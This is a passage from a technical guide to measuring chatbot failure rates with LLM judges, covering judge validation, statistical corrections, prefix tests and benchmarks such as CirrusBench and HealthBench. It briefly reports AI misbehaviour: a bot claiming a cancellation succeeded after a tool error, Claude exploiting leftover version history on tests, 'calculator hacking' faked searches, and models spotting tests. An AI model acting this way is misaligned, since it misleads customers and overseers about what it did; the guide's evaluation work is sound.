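2. The development set, 40–45%, shows where the judge disagrees with the expert. The team revises the prompt and runs the judge on this set again, as often as it likes.
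3. The test set, also 40–45%, stays unused until the team has finished making changes.

The development and test sets should each contain 30 to 50 passes and 30 to 50 failures where possible. Repeatedly revising a prompt can overfit it to the development set, even when the prompt contains none of that set's examples, so only the test set gives a fair measure of the prompt's performance.

Suppose the shop's test set for invented rules has 40 failures and 40 good cases. The judge flags 34 of the failures and passes 38 of the good cases, for a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 95%. The 95% Wilson intervals are 71% to 93% for sensitivity and 83% to 99% for specificity. A test set of this size is enough to reject a bad judge, but it leaves a lot of uncertainty about how accurate a good one is.

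Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, can be high even when a judge is useless. If 2% of conversations contain an invented rule, a judge that passes everything is 98% accurate. When failures are rare, false alarms can also outnumber the real failures a judge catches. If a failure occurs in 100 of 10,000 conversations, a judge with the rates above flags 85 of them along with 495 good conversations, so only about one flag in seven is a real failure.

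Labels are also hard to collect when failures are rare. At a 2% failure rate, the expert would need to review about 4,000 random traces to find 80 failures, so she will probably search for likely failures instead. Searching tends to find obvious examples, which may make the judge look more sensitive than it is on live traffic.

If agreement stays low, the guide recommends reading some of the disagreements before trying automatic tuning. The judge may lack a document it needs, or the labels may be wrong. According to the guide, using the same model for the bot and the judge is generally fine, provided the judge does well on the test set. Researchers have found that models can favour their own outputs, but if that makes a judge miss failures, its measured sensitivity should fall.

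### Tuning the judge's prompt

Nubank's work on a card-delivery bot shows what automatic tuning can add. Gupta reports that three operations analysts labelled each example and wrote down their reasons, with the majority vote as the final label. GPT-4.1-mini served as the judge, first with a short hand-written prompt. A program called GEPA then had a stronger model, GPT-5.1, study the judge's errors and the analysts' explanations and propose changes to the prompt. It ran about 500 iterations, keeping the versions that did best. Accuracy on examples held back for testing was as follows:

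| What the judge checked | Labelled examples | Always guessing the commoner label | Hand-written prompt | Tuned prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Card reissue failures | 888 | 51.1% | 77.8% | 82.0% |
| Verification of customer input | 90 | 77.8% | 68.9% | 88.9% |
| Use of delivery data | 816 | 56.6% | 58.1% | 73.0% |
| Conciseness | 246 | 51.1% | 74.0% | 76.9% |

The rise from 58% to 73% on delivery data is the most convincing result, because holding out 30% of the 816 examples would give a test set of about 245. But the tuned judge was still wrong more than a quarter of the time.

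The 88.9% for customer input is much less certain. It corresponds to 24 correct out of 27 test cases, which are 30% of the 90 examples. The 95% interval runs from about 72% to 96%, which includes the 77.8% that constant guessing achieves. Gupta gives a margin of ±0.00 because the judge scored the same in five reruns on the same test cases, but that margin doesn't account for chance in which 27 cases were in the test. Gupta also takes the hand-written prompt's poor result here as a warning about writing prompts by hand, although that prompt got only two or three fewer cases right than constant guessing would.

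Tuning also made different models agree more. On reissue failures, Cohen's kappa between GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini rose from 0.00 to 0.745, and kappa between GPT-5 and o3 reached 0.950 after tuning. The first pair started at zero because GPT-4.1-mini gave every case the same verdict. This seems inconsistent with the 77.8% accuracy reported for that model with a hand-written prompt, since a single verdict would be right only about half the time. Perhaps the two experiments used different prompts.

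High agreement suggests that the criteria had become clearer, but the verdicts could still be wrong, because seven models given the same mistaken criterion could agree perfectly. The accuracy figures don't separate missed failures from false alarms, so an evaluator can't use them to correct a measured failure rate.

### Failures that reach the judge's notes but not the release gate

Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, compared automatic grading with human review for a bot that takes orders for a Singapore coffee brand. The bot keeps a cart and should place an order only after the customer confirms it. A test program played the customers, in English and Mandarin, in conversations of five to nine turns that the study calls rounds. An LLM judge gave each round a pass or fail for intent, brand voice and personalisation, and could note suspected bugs. A separate release gate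 decided whether the bot had passed. Human reviewers read the full conversations and tool calls.

| Rounds reviewed | Found by people | Caught automatically | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 166–196 | 9 recurring patterns of failure | 2 (22%) | 6% to 55% |
| 166–265 | 23 separate defects | 0 | 0% to 14% |

The paper attributes the two catches to the gate. But the gate passed all 100 rounds in the larger batch, which includes the smaller one, so the catches probably came from a separate log of low scores. In a later batch of 160 rounds, people confirmed 85 of 147 suspected issues. Some were old faults that had returned after a fix, and the gate had missed those too.

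Zhang and colleagues sorted the defects by how much of the conversation a grader needs in order to recognise them:

| Defect | Evidence needed | Rated chance that the judge catches it |
|---|---|---|
| Made-up statistic | One turn | Medium |
| Reply in the wrong language | One turn | Medium |
| Wrong price or total | One turn and the cart data | Low |
| Item in the cart that the customer didn't order | Several turns | Low |
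| Order placed without confirmation, or blocked despite it | Several turns | Very low |
| Bot still stuck in a handoff after the customer says "never mind" | Whole conversation | Almost none |
| Bot loses track of which order "confirm" refers to | Whole conversation | Almost none |

In one test, the customer fills a cart, mentions a dairy allergy and asks the bot to confirm the order. The final reply may sound fine on its own, so a grader has to check the allergy against the items in the cart to see the problem. The shop's repeated requests for an order number are a milder failure that also shows up only when the grader reads the earlier turns.

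The ratings in the table are the researchers' judgements, not based on counts, and the judge's notes do not entirely support them. The judge noted suspected bugs in 125 of 220 rounds. Of these, 114 concerned the cart or the confirmation step, which are mostly the defects that take several turns to recognise. The rubric had no category for them, so the judge marked 113 of the 114 under brand voice. Half of the 30 patterns that people confirmed across the study were in areas the rubric didn't cover, including safety and keeping track of the cart.

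None of the 125 notes affected the release gate, which did not use the judge's scores. The gate failed a round only if the bot crashed, gave no response or broke a fixed rule. In an earlier set of 381 rounds, all 121 failures it reported were missing responses.

Zhang and colleagues suggest adding the missing categories, connecting them to the gate and showing the judge how the cart changes between turns. They haven't tested these changes, and their own data give reason for caution. Two annotators who read 80 rounds without seeing the judge's output found defects in 16 of them (20%) between them, while the judge wrote notes on 57% of rounds. If those 80 rounds were typical, either most of the notes were false alarms or the annotators missed many defects. A gate connected directly to the notes might have blocked many good conversations, so a team would need to measure the judge's specificity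 before connecting them.

The study covers one bot, one brand and one judge. Its test program favoured scenarios that depend on earlier turns, such as cancellations and detailed dietary requests, so the gate might do better on ordinary traffic. The count of 23 defects came from a single analyst. The two annotators agreed moderately well on whether a round had a defect (kappa 0.61), but the interval ran from 0.33 to 0.83. Zhang and colleagues expect the general pattern to hold elsewhere, but not the exact percentages.

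### Auditing judges and reviewers together

Luo and Gao's audits at Meta measured judges on live traffic over a longer period. Their main measure is the net detection rate, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. A perfect judge scores 1. A judge that flags 30% of conversations at random scores 0, because it flags 30% of the failures and passes 70% of the good cases. Auditors compared the judges' output with independently reviewed labels for two kinds of failure, one caused by the model and the other by missing business knowledge:

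| Cause of failure | Initial audit | Second audit | Third audit | Final audit | Human comparison at the final audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | −0.022 | 0.22 | 0.33 | 0.550 | 0.611 |
| Missing business knowledge | 0.299 | 0.45 | 0.518 | 0.686 | 0.553 |

The judges had been in use for over a year before the initial audit, and measurements of the individual components had looked acceptable. But their combined verdict on model failures was no better than chance. The shop should therefore test the final verdict as well as each judge, especially if several rules turn the judges' outputs into that verdict.

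In the final audit, the judges did better than the human comparison on missing knowledge and slightly worse on model failures. Luo and Gao call the comparison a "human co-pilot". Elsewhere in the paper, "co-pilot" means people and judges working together, so the human reviewers may not have worked alone.

A separate comparison at Meta measured the accuracy of an LLM judge, human reviewers and a process that combines them. In the combined process, the judge and a reviewer label each conversation independently, and a more skilled reviewer settles disagreements after seeing both labels and the judge's reasoning. When deciding whether one agent's conversations completed the customer's task, the judge was right 75.6% of the time, the human reviewers 67.9% and the combined process 82.1%. For another agent, the figures were 75.0%, 75.0% and 81.7%. Some of the gain may come from the extra expert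 review.

These studies were observational and had no confidence intervals. Meta changed its guidelines, judges and reviewer training during the same months, so it is impossible to tell which change helped. In a related continuous record for one agent, the improvement levelled off after four and a half months.

The net detection rate also determines how much of a real change appears in the measured score. If the final judges' error rates stay fixed and the net detection rate is 0.55, a true drop of four percentage points in the model's failure rate lowers the measured rate by only 2.2 points ($4\times0.55=2.2$).

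### The Rogan–Gladen correction

The same relationship can be used to recover the true rate. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the method in 1978 for medical screening tests. Let $\theta$ be the true failure rate, $q_1$ the judge's sensitivity and $q_0$ its specificity. The share of conversations that the judge flags, $p$, is made up of the failures it catches and its false alarms:

$$p=q_1\theta+(1-q_0)(1-\theta)=(q_1+q_0-1)\,\theta+(1-q_0)$$

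Solving for $\theta$ gives

$$\theta=\frac{p+q_0-1}{q_1+q_0-1}$$

The denominator is the net detection rate. Suppose a judge flags 1,000 of the shop's 10,000 conversations, or 10%. If the judge's sensitivity is 0.80 and its specificity is 0.95, the true failure rate is $0.05/0.75=6.7\%$. The 667 real failures produce about 533 flags, and the 9,333 good conversations produce about 467 false alarms. If the sensitivity is instead 0.50 and the specificity 0.99, the true failure rate is $0.09/0.49=18.4\%$. This judge misses half of the failures and raises few false alarms, so the share of conversations it flags is lower than the true failure rate.

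*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that a judge's uncorrected failure rate is too high when the true rate is below a certain threshold, and too low when it is above. For the shop's more sensitive judge, that threshold is 20%. A well-run bot usually fails less often than that, so false alarms will tend to make it look worse than it is.

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used the correction in a comparison of human and AI reviews of scientific papers. A GPT-5.4 judge decided whether pairs of reviewers had made the same criticism, with a sensitivity of 87.1% and a specificity of 96.8%. At these rates, the formula reduces a measured rate of 5% to 2.1% but leaves 20% almost unchanged. The shop's rarer failures would likewise need the largest relative corrections.

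#### How label error widens the interval

The shop has to estimate sensitivity and specificity from a limited number of labels. If the judge reads $n$ conversations, and an expert has labelled $m_1$ failures and $m_0$ good cases, Lee and colleagues give the approximate variance of the corrected rate as

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat\theta)\approx\frac{1}{(q_1+q_0-1)^2}\left[\frac{p(1-p)}{n}+\theta^2\,\frac{q_1(1-q_1)}{m_1}+(1-\theta)^2\,\frac{q_0(1-q_0)}{m_0}\right]$$

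In the example with a true rate of 6.7%, suppose $n$ is 10,000 and the expert labels 50 failures and 50 good cases. Ignoring the judge's errors would give a rate of 10% with a narrow 95% interval, 9.4% to 10.6%, that excludes the true rate. The corrected standard error is 3.9 percentage points, and the interval runs from zero to about 14%.

Nearly all of that uncertainty comes from the specificity, because most conversations are good and a small error in the false-alarm rate affects all of them. Lee and colleagues therefore recommend splitting the labels unevenly. In this example, their rule gives about 82 good cases and 18 failures, which lowers the standard error to 3.1 points.

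Reading 100 random conversations and ignoring the judge would give an even smaller standard error, 2.5 points. Lee and colleagues calculate how accurate a judge must be for the corrected estimate to beat human labels alone, given the same number of labels. If sensitivity and specificity are equal and the judge can read unlimited conversations, both must exceed about 85% even in the best case, where half of the conversations fail. At the shop's overall failure rate of 8.9%, both must exceed about 93%. None of the seven judges they tested was accurate enough on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two models' answers, but GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval, another test of models' answers.

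### Where the correction breaks down

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the formula becomes unstable when sensitivity and specificity add up to nearly 1. At Meta's initial net detection rate of −0.022, the formula would have multiplied any error in the numerator by about 45 and reversed its sign. The judge must do better than random guessing, which *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) states as an assumption.

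The result can also fall below zero. If a judge with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95 flags only 3% of conversations, fewer than its expected false alarms, the formula gives −2.7%. Analysts usually report zero then, but some conversations may still have failed.

Zhang and colleagues point out that no correction could have recovered the 23 defects from a gate that reported none. For a gate that flags 10% of conversations, they calculate a true defect rate of 29% to 56%, which they present only as a rough illustration. The calculation uses a guessed specificity, and its figure for sensitivity is the share of recurring patterns caught, not the share of individual failures.

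Finally, the correction still works if the bot's failure rate changes, but it assumes that the judge's error rates stay the same as on the labelled examples. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* makes the same point about reusing one set of labels for several models. Suppose 10% of conversations fail under both the old and new versions of the bot, but the new one words its invented rules more plausibly. If the judge's sensitivity falls from 0.80 to 0.60 and the shop keeps using the old value, the corrected failure rate drops from 10% to 7.3%, even though the true rate hasn't changed.

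A poorly chosen set of labels can cause a similar error. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) considers a judge that makes more mistakes on high-risk or widely seen posts. Labels from a convenience sample will then give the wrong error rates for the judge, and so the wrong correction. The shop has this problem if it validates a judge mostly on conversations about returns and then uses it on conversations about gift cards.

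### Prediction-powered inference and the labels a judge can save

Prediction-powered inference corrects the failure rate measured by the judge without estimating its sensitivity or specificity. An expert labels a random sample of conversations, and the team subtracts the expert's failure rate on that sample from the judge's. They then subtract this difference from the judge's rate on the remaining conversations to get the corrected estimate. If the judge flags 11 of 100 sampled conversations and the expert finds 8 failures, the judge's rate is 3 percentage points too high. If the judge flags 10% of the remaining conversations, the corrected estimate is 7%.

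A refined version, called PPI++, adjusts how much weight the judge receives:

$$\hat\theta=\bar Y_{\text{sample}}+\lambda\,(\hat p_{\text{rest}}-\hat p_{\text{sample}})$$

Here $\bar Y_{\text{sample}}$ is the failure rate in the sample according to the expert's verdicts, and the two $\hat p$ terms are the failure rates according to the judge's verdicts on the remaining conversations and on the sample. Setting $\lambda$ to 0 ignores the judge, while setting it to 1 gives the simpler method. The best value depends on how well the judge's verdicts track the expert's.

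Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that in large samples even the simpler method is at least as precise as Rogan–Gladen, and that the best-tuned version is as precise as any standard method can be with pass/fail data. Their formulas give these results for the shop's example, with a true failure rate of 6.7% and 100 conversations labelled at random:

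| Method | Standard error |
|---|---|
| Judge alone, uncorrected | 0.3 points, but the estimate is 3.3 points too high |
| Rogan–Gladen | 3.2 points |
| Expert labels alone | 2.5 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | 2.4 points |
| PPI++ with the best $\lambda$ | 2.0 points |

Their lower limit on the variance also puts a ceiling on the number of labels a judge can save. Let $r$ be the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the expert's. With unlimited verdicts from the judge, the limit simplifies to

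$$\frac{\text{labels needed with the judge}}{\text{labels needed without it}}\ge 1-r^2$$

In the shop's example, $r$ is 0.62, so the judge can save at most 39% of the labels, even if it grades another million conversations. Saving half requires a correlation of 0.71, and saving 90% requires 0.95. The limit applies to methods that use only pass/fail verdicts, so a judge that also gave useful confidence scores might save more.

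Chen and colleagues tested the methods on people's votes between Claude Opus 4 and three other models, using 10% of the votes (40 to 50 per comparison) as human labels. The judges were weak, with net detection rates between 0.14 and 0.46. On a scale where a width of 1 covers every possible answer, the 90% intervals were 0.76 to 0.96 wide with Rogan–Gladen and 0.27 to 0.30 wide with PPI++. The human labels alone would give intervals about 0.25 wide by the ordinary formula, so even with PPI++, the better correction, these judges seem to have added almost nothing.

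Prediction-powered inference needs a random sample, but the balanced test set from the validation procedure has far more failures than live traffic does. In a set of 50 failures and 50 good cases, the shop's judge would flag about 42.5% when the true figure is 50%. Adding that 7.5-point difference to the 10% the judge flags in live traffic would give a failure rate of 17.5%, when the true rate is 6.7%. For this situation, Lee and colleagues defend the older Rogan–Gladen method, which still gives the right answer on average, provided the judge's error rates are the same in the test set and in live traffic.

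The shop can use the balanced set to develop the judge and choose between prompts, then label about 100 new random conversations whenever it wants an estimate of the live failure rate. The head of support already reads random traces for error analysis, and these can serve as the sample as long as she records her own verdicts before seeing the judge's.

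## Scoring one step of a conversation at a time

The head of support's labeled traces can also serve as tests for the next version of the bot. A prefix test gives that version the first N−1 turns of a real conversation and scores only the next turn it produces. hamel.dev's guide calls this N-1 testing and finds that it often works better than inventing a whole conversation, because the earlier turns are real, but that it is less flexible.

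### Replaying an order cancellation

In one of the ten traces read earlier, a customer wanted to cancel an order, the cancel tool returned an error, and the bot confirmed the cancellation anyway. Suppose the customer had accidentally ordered the same toaster twice. The bot looked up his account, found open orders 4471 and 4472, and asked which to cancel. He answered "the second one, yes", and the bot called the cancel tool for 4472.

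The shop can turn this into a prefix test in four stages:

1. Cut the conversation just before a decision and delete everything after the cut.
2. Restore what the bot could see and change at that moment: the chat so far, the retrieved help pages, the two open orders and the date.
3. Let the new bot take one step.
4. Score that step.

One cut isn't enough here. If the opening already contains "the second one, yes", the bot can't fail to get approval. And if the cancel tool works in the test, nobody learns what the bot says when it doesn't. Three cuts of the same conversation cover five checks:

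| Cut after | Check | The new bot passes if | Grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| The lookup finds two orders | Customer approval | It doesn't cancel anything before he has chosen an order | Code |
| "The second one, yes" | Tool chosen | It calls the cancel tool and not the refund tool | Code |
| "The second one, yes" | Order number | The call contains 4472 | Code |
| "The second one, yes" | Tool's result | The tool reports success, and the test database shows 4472 cancelled and 4471 open | Code |
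| The cancel tool returns an error | Claim to the customer | The reply doesn't say that the order is cancelled | LLM judge |

hamel.dev's guide recommends keeping such checks separate. A single pass or fail would not distinguish a bot that picks the wrong order from one that picks the right order and misreports the result. Each run generates only one step, so the shop can afford to run every cut ten times and see how often the bot gets it right.

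Restoring the state takes the most work. Both toasters may have been delivered by the time of the test, so a lookup in the live database could contradict the chat. The shop can rebuild the two orders from the lookup result in the trace and put them in a test database. *CirrusBench* (Yu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark made from real cloud-support tickets, instead plays back the recorded results of the original tool calls. That works only if the new bot makes the same calls, because there is no recorded result for a lookup the old bot didn't make.

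A language model can fill such gaps by inventing plausible tool results. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tried this at OpenAI on about 120,000 of its employees' coding sessions. A second model saw one real and one simulated continuation of a session and had to pick the real one. At first it picked the simulated one only 11.6% of the time. After the researchers gave the simulator the original session, the code as it stood that day, a database of past tool calls and read-only access to network services, that figure rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The shop's bot has only three kinds of action, so a test copy of the order database should be simpler and more reliable than simulated tool results.

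A bot can also cheat by using data left over from earlier runs. Anthropic found that Claude gained an unfair advantage on some internal tests by reading the version history from previous attempts.

### Where to cut

Where to cut the conversation depends on the purpose of the test. To check that a known failure stays fixed, the shop cuts immediately before the step that went wrong. If it cuts later and the opening includes the old bot's false confirmation, the test measures whether the new bot notices and corrects a mistake it didn't make. This is also worth testing, but it should have its own score.

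To estimate how a new version will do on ordinary traffic, the shop should choose cuts at random. Williams and colleagues drew customer messages uniformly from recent conversations and cut after each one. A ten-turn conversation is then ten times as likely to be selected as a one-turn conversation, so the result is a failure rate per reply, not per conversation. Yu and colleagues had a language model mark the turns where the support agent had to make a decision or update information, such as working out what the customer wanted or choosing a tool. Testing only these turns leaves out replies like "you're welcome", but the score no longer describes an average reply.

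Wherever a conversation is cut for scoring, the bot has to receive everything before the cut. *MDIA* (2026), a paper on a medical diagnosis system, found that reference code for HealthBench Professional didn't always provide this context. The benchmark has 525 cases drawn from clinicians' chats with a model, and in 115 of them the clinician sends a second message that refines the question. The code passed on only that last message, although the grading criteria assumed the model had seen the earlier context. A low score on those cases could reflect the missing context rather than the model's ability.

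### The first failure and the transition matrix

For a long conversation, hamel.dev's guide suggests deciding first whether the customer got what he wanted, then reading the messages he could see, and only then looking at the tool calls. If the reviewer still can't tell which step caused the problem, she can replace the suspect step with a correct one and let the bot continue. If the next step is correct on most runs, she has probably found the cause.

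A transition failure matrix collects these findings. Each row is the last step that went well, and each column is the first that failed. For 40 failed cancellations, the shop's matrix might look like this:

| Last good step | Lookup | Question about which order | Cancel call | Closing reply | Handoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Lookup | – | 4 | 9 | 2 | 0 |
| Question about which order | – | – | 3 | 1 | 0 |
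| Cancel call | – | – | – | 14 | 1 |

In 14 conversations, the largest count, the bot made the right cancel call and then misreported what happened. In 9, it went straight from the lookup to cancelling without asking. The shop would start with those two cells and use them to decide where to cut the conversations, after the tool's result in the first case and after the lookup in the second.

The counts show where most failures happen, but the bot may have a higher failure rate elsewhere. If 350 conversations reached the closing reply after a correct cancel call, 14 failures there are a failure rate of 4%. If only five needed a handoff at that point, one failure is a rate of 20%. To calculate these rates, the shop also needs to count how many conversations made each transition successfully.

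### When one question is enough

Some failures that appear late in a conversation are not caused by the earlier turns. hamel.dev's guide gives the example of a shopping bot that states the wrong returns policy in its fourth turn. If asking "What is the return window for product X1000?" in a fresh chat produces the same wrong answer, the problem is in the bot's knowledge or its search of the help pages. The shop could test the hygiene rule its bot invented for headphones in the same way. A single question costs less to run than a full conversation and is much easier to debug.

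The single-question version has to include everything the customer had said by that point. For the toaster, it would be "I have two open orders, 4471 and 4472. Please cancel 4472." If the bot answers this correctly, the shop should run both versions several times before concluding that the context caused the original failure, which may have been chance. A bot that handles the single message well but fails when the conversation starts from the original opening has trouble with information that arrives in pieces.

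A bot may stay stuck in a handoff after the customer says "never mind". A test for this failure must include the earlier turns, because a single question can't reproduce the customer's change of mind.

### Support tickets in CirrusBench

CirrusBench has 1,500 tasks without tools and 425 with them, drawn from 20 categories of cloud-support tickets that ended in a solution. Each task contains one or more checkpoints, or marked decisions. At each checkpoint, the bot receives up to five relevant documents and writes a reply, makes a tool call, or both. DeepSeek-V3.2 judges whether the reply covers the key information in the human agent's reply at that point. Separate checks test whether the bot was right to call a tool, chose the correct one, and filled in the inputs properly.

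The results were poor. On their first attempt, these models completed the following shares of tasks:

| Model | Tasks with tools | Tasks without tools |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 16.7% | 23.8% |
| GPT-5-mini | 15.2% | 22.1% |
| Qwen3-Max | 14.3% | 17.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 10.3% | 16.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 9.6% | 15.2% |
| GPT-4o | 6.8% | 7.0% |

These models are old, and today's may do much better, but the separate tool checks are still informative. Across three ranges of input length, GPT-5 was right about whether to call a tool in about 53% of cases and picked the correct tool in 44–48%, but supplied valid inputs in only 24–27%. Yu and colleagues also found that models did worst where the human agent had asked a question. The models tended to offer a solution before they had the facts.

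Part of the low success rate may come from the grader. When compared with 141 expert judgements, it rejected 69 of 72 inadequate replies but passed only 60 of 69 good ones (87%). If its errors were independent, a faultless bot would pass four checkpoints only 57% of the time. Grader errors can't explain most of GPT-5's failures, though, because the model completed only 46% of tasks with a single checkpoint.

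### HealthBench and rubrics for the next reply

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, applies the same idea to medical advice. According to *Medmarks* (2026), a collection of medical benchmarks, HealthBench has 5,000 conversations and 48,562 grading criteria written by 262 physicians. The model being tested writes the next reply in each conversation. Most of the conversations are synthetic, so HealthBench is more useful as an example of how to grade an open-ended step than as evidence of what patients type.

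Each criterion $j$ in conversation $i$ carries points $w_{ij}$ between −10 and 10, with negative points for things a reply should not do. A judge reads the whole conversation but scores only the last reply, one criterion at a time, giving $z_{ij}=1$ if the reply meets the criterion and 0 if not. *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) describes the calculation, which divides the points earned by the points available:

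$$s_i=\frac{\sum_j z_{ij}\,w_{ij}}{\sum_{j:\,w_{ij}>0} w_{ij}}$$

The final score is the average of the conversation scores, so a conversation with 30 criteria counts no more than one with five. The judge's prompt, which *HealthBench-Psych* (2026) reproduces, includes an instruction for criteria that describe faults. If the criterion is "Is overly verbose" and the reply is concise, the judge must answer that the reply does not meet the criterion, even though the reply is good.

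In the toaster example, after the cancel tool returns its error, the shop might give a reply 8 points for saying the order is still open, 5 for offering to try again or hand over to a person, 2 for an apology, and −10 for claiming the order is cancelled. A reply that admits the problem and apologises scores 10 out of 15, or 67%. One that apologises, offers help and claims the cancellation went through scores −3 out of 15, or −20%. Without the negative criterion, that second reply would have scored 47% despite its false claim.

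OpenAI earlier reported scores of 32.0% for GPT-4o and 59.8% for o3 on the full benchmark. On HealthBench Hard, a subset of 1,000 difficult conversations, GPT-4o scored 0 and o3 scored 31.6%. LLM Reference, a website that tracks benchmark results, lists GPT-5.6 Sol at 31.1% on the same subset in June 2026, or 33.1% after an adjustment for the length of its replies. The site doesn't record the test setup, so the raw scores may not be comparable, and the similar results for o3 and GPT-5.6 Sol may not mean that models made little progress in a year.

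### Forecasting live behaviour from old conversations

A company mostly wants step scores so it can predict how its bot will behave after release. OpenAI has tested directly whether such scores can do this. Three of its researchers published work on "production evaluations" in December 2025, and Williams and colleagues followed in July 2026 with an analysis of about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four model releases. They removed identifying details, cut each conversation after a user's message and had the newer model write the next reply. LLM judges then counted 20 kinds of misbehaviour, including hateful content and deceiving the user about tool use. After each release, the same judges counted the same kinds of misbehaviour in live traffic.

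When a kind of misbehaviour became at least 1.5 times more or less common, the replays had predicted the direction correctly in 84% of cases. OpenAI's usual test, a collection of prompts that had caused trouble before, applies to only 13 of these cases. The replays were right in 12 of them and the usual test in 7.

Predicting the actual rate was harder. These are some of the results for GPT-5.4, per 100,000 replies:

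| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2, live | GPT-5.2, replayed | GPT-5.4, replayed (the forecast) | GPT-5.4, live |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 17.8 | 14.3 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 24.9 | 26.2 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 37.6 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Sexual content | 88.7 | 100.3 | 92.1 | 110.2 |

For harassment, assuming that nothing would change gave a better forecast than the replays. Over all 20 kinds, the replays came closer in 11, but they were no better on the statistical score that the researchers had chosen in advance. They came closer for 8 of the 11 kinds whose rate changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, and for only 3 of the other 9. The poor results on those 9 matter less, because a company tests a new version mainly to find out whether something has changed.

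The results in the third column may allow a partial correction. Replays of GPT-5.2 also showed too little harassment, 37.6 against 56.0 in live traffic, so the replay was probably missing some. Scaling the GPT-5.4 forecast by the same ratio gives 54, much closer to the true 63.4. The same adjustment moves the forecast for hate from 25 to 31, closer to the true 39, but makes the forecast for sexual content worse. The shop should at least replay its old bot along with the new one, so that any fault in the setup affects both.

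The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator and behaves as though it had searched for something. The forecast for GPT-5.4 was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the live rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues trace most of their large errors to differences between the test setup and the live system. To isolate the effect of using another model's conversations, they compared GPT-5.4's replies to openings from GPT-5.2's traffic with its replies to openings from its own traffic. They calculate that with a perfect setup, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

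OpenAI needed so many conversations because it was looking for rare events. The shop's failures are far more common. If 3% of steps fail, 400 independent prefixes estimate the failure rate with a standard error of about 0.9 percentage points.

Another advantage of real openings is that they don't look like a test. GPT-5.2 identified conversations from standard evaluations as tests at least 98.9% of the time, but mistook only about 5% of real ChatGPT conversations for tests. The rate for replays was much closer to 5%. If a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, its score on invented conversations may not predict how it will behave with customers.

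### Openings the new bot would never reach

The finding that borrowed openings do little harm comes from successive models in one family, but a support bot can change more abruptly between versions. If few of the new version's conversations resemble the old version's by the third turn, a good score on the old openings is weak evidence that the new version works well.

CirrusBench handles this by keeping the new bot's replies in the conversation history. After each acceptable reply, a language model playing the customer judges whether the next recorded message would still make sense. If it wouldn't, the test ends there. A reply that also covers later checkpoints gets credit for them. Yu and colleagues give an accuracy figure for their grader but not for this customer model. The share of tests that end early would also show the shop how much its new bot differs from the old one. When that share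 is high, the shop needs fresh conversation openings or a simulated user who can respond to whatever the bot says.

### From steps to whole conversations

A step score also overstates how well the whole conversation goes for a customer. If a bot gets each step right 97% of the time and its errors are independent, it completes an eight-step conversation without a mistake only 78% of the time ($0.97^8$).

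Independence is a strong assumption, but the exact formula doesn't need it:

$$P(\text{all } n \text{ steps good})=\prod_{i=1}^{n}P(\text{step } i \text{ good}\mid \text{all earlier steps good})$$

A prefix test can estimate each factor, provided that every step before the cut was good and that the openings resemble those the new bot would produce. Pooling all the steps into one average, however, loses the information needed to work out how many conversations are free of mistakes. Suppose 90% of conversations are easy, with 99% of steps right, and 10% are hard, with 79% right. The average is still 97%, but 85% of eight-step conversations are free of mistakes, rather than the 78% found by multiplying the average across eight steps, because the errors cluster in the hard conversations. With an average of 97% at each of the eight steps, the share of mistake-free conversations could be anywhere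 from 76%, if no conversation has more than one error, to 97%, if the same conversations fail at every step. Some errors are also recoverable. A bot that looks up the wrong order and then corrects itself has failed a step but may still satisfy the customer.

CirrusBench shows the effect in real tickets. GPT-5 completed 45.8% of tasks with one checkpoint, 28.1% with two, 17.4% with three and 9.2% with four. Yu and colleagues attribute the decline to small errors that build up over the conversation. But if errors were independent and every checkpoint were as hard as the one in single-checkpoint tasks, the last three figures would be 21%, 10% and 4%. GPT-5 did better than that, so having to pass more checkpoints is enough to explain the decline. It may have done better because the longer tickets had easier checkpoints and because one reply can clear several.

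Other experiments do find that models get worse when a task is spread over several turns. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) split the complete instructions for 600 tasks into pieces that a simulated user revealed one at a time. Across 15 models and more than 200,000 simulated conversations, performance was on average 39% lower than with the complete instructions. When the models received the same pieces together in one message, they kept 95% of their original performance, so the rewording doesn't explain the drop. The gap between each model's good and bad runs on the same task also more than doubled, while its best runs declined much less than its average.

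Laban and colleagues found that models guess at missing details, propose an answer too soon and then keep relying on it after the user has supplied the facts. This is especially a problem for prefix tests, because an opening in which the old bot asked sensible questions contains none of the new bot's premature guesses. The new bot therefore starts from a better position than it would have reached on its own.

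Newer models have the same weakness to varying degrees. In *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (Tack, Laban and Neville, 2026), simulated users added details, changed them and switched tasks, always ending with a request whose correct answer was known. After six such changes, GPT 5.5's score fell from 99% to 80.5% on school maths problems. On 50 software tasks it fell from 86% to 80%, a difference of three tasks. In *ThReadMed-QA* (2026), which uses real patients' questions, GPT-5's score dropped from 75.2 on the first question to 59.0 on the first follow-up, although follow-ups may simply be harder. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) tested models that search documents before they answer and found at least one that kept nearly all of its single-turn performance. A shop can measure whether, and by how much, its own bot gets worse by comparing the split and single-message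 versions of the same requests.

### Defects that exist only between turns

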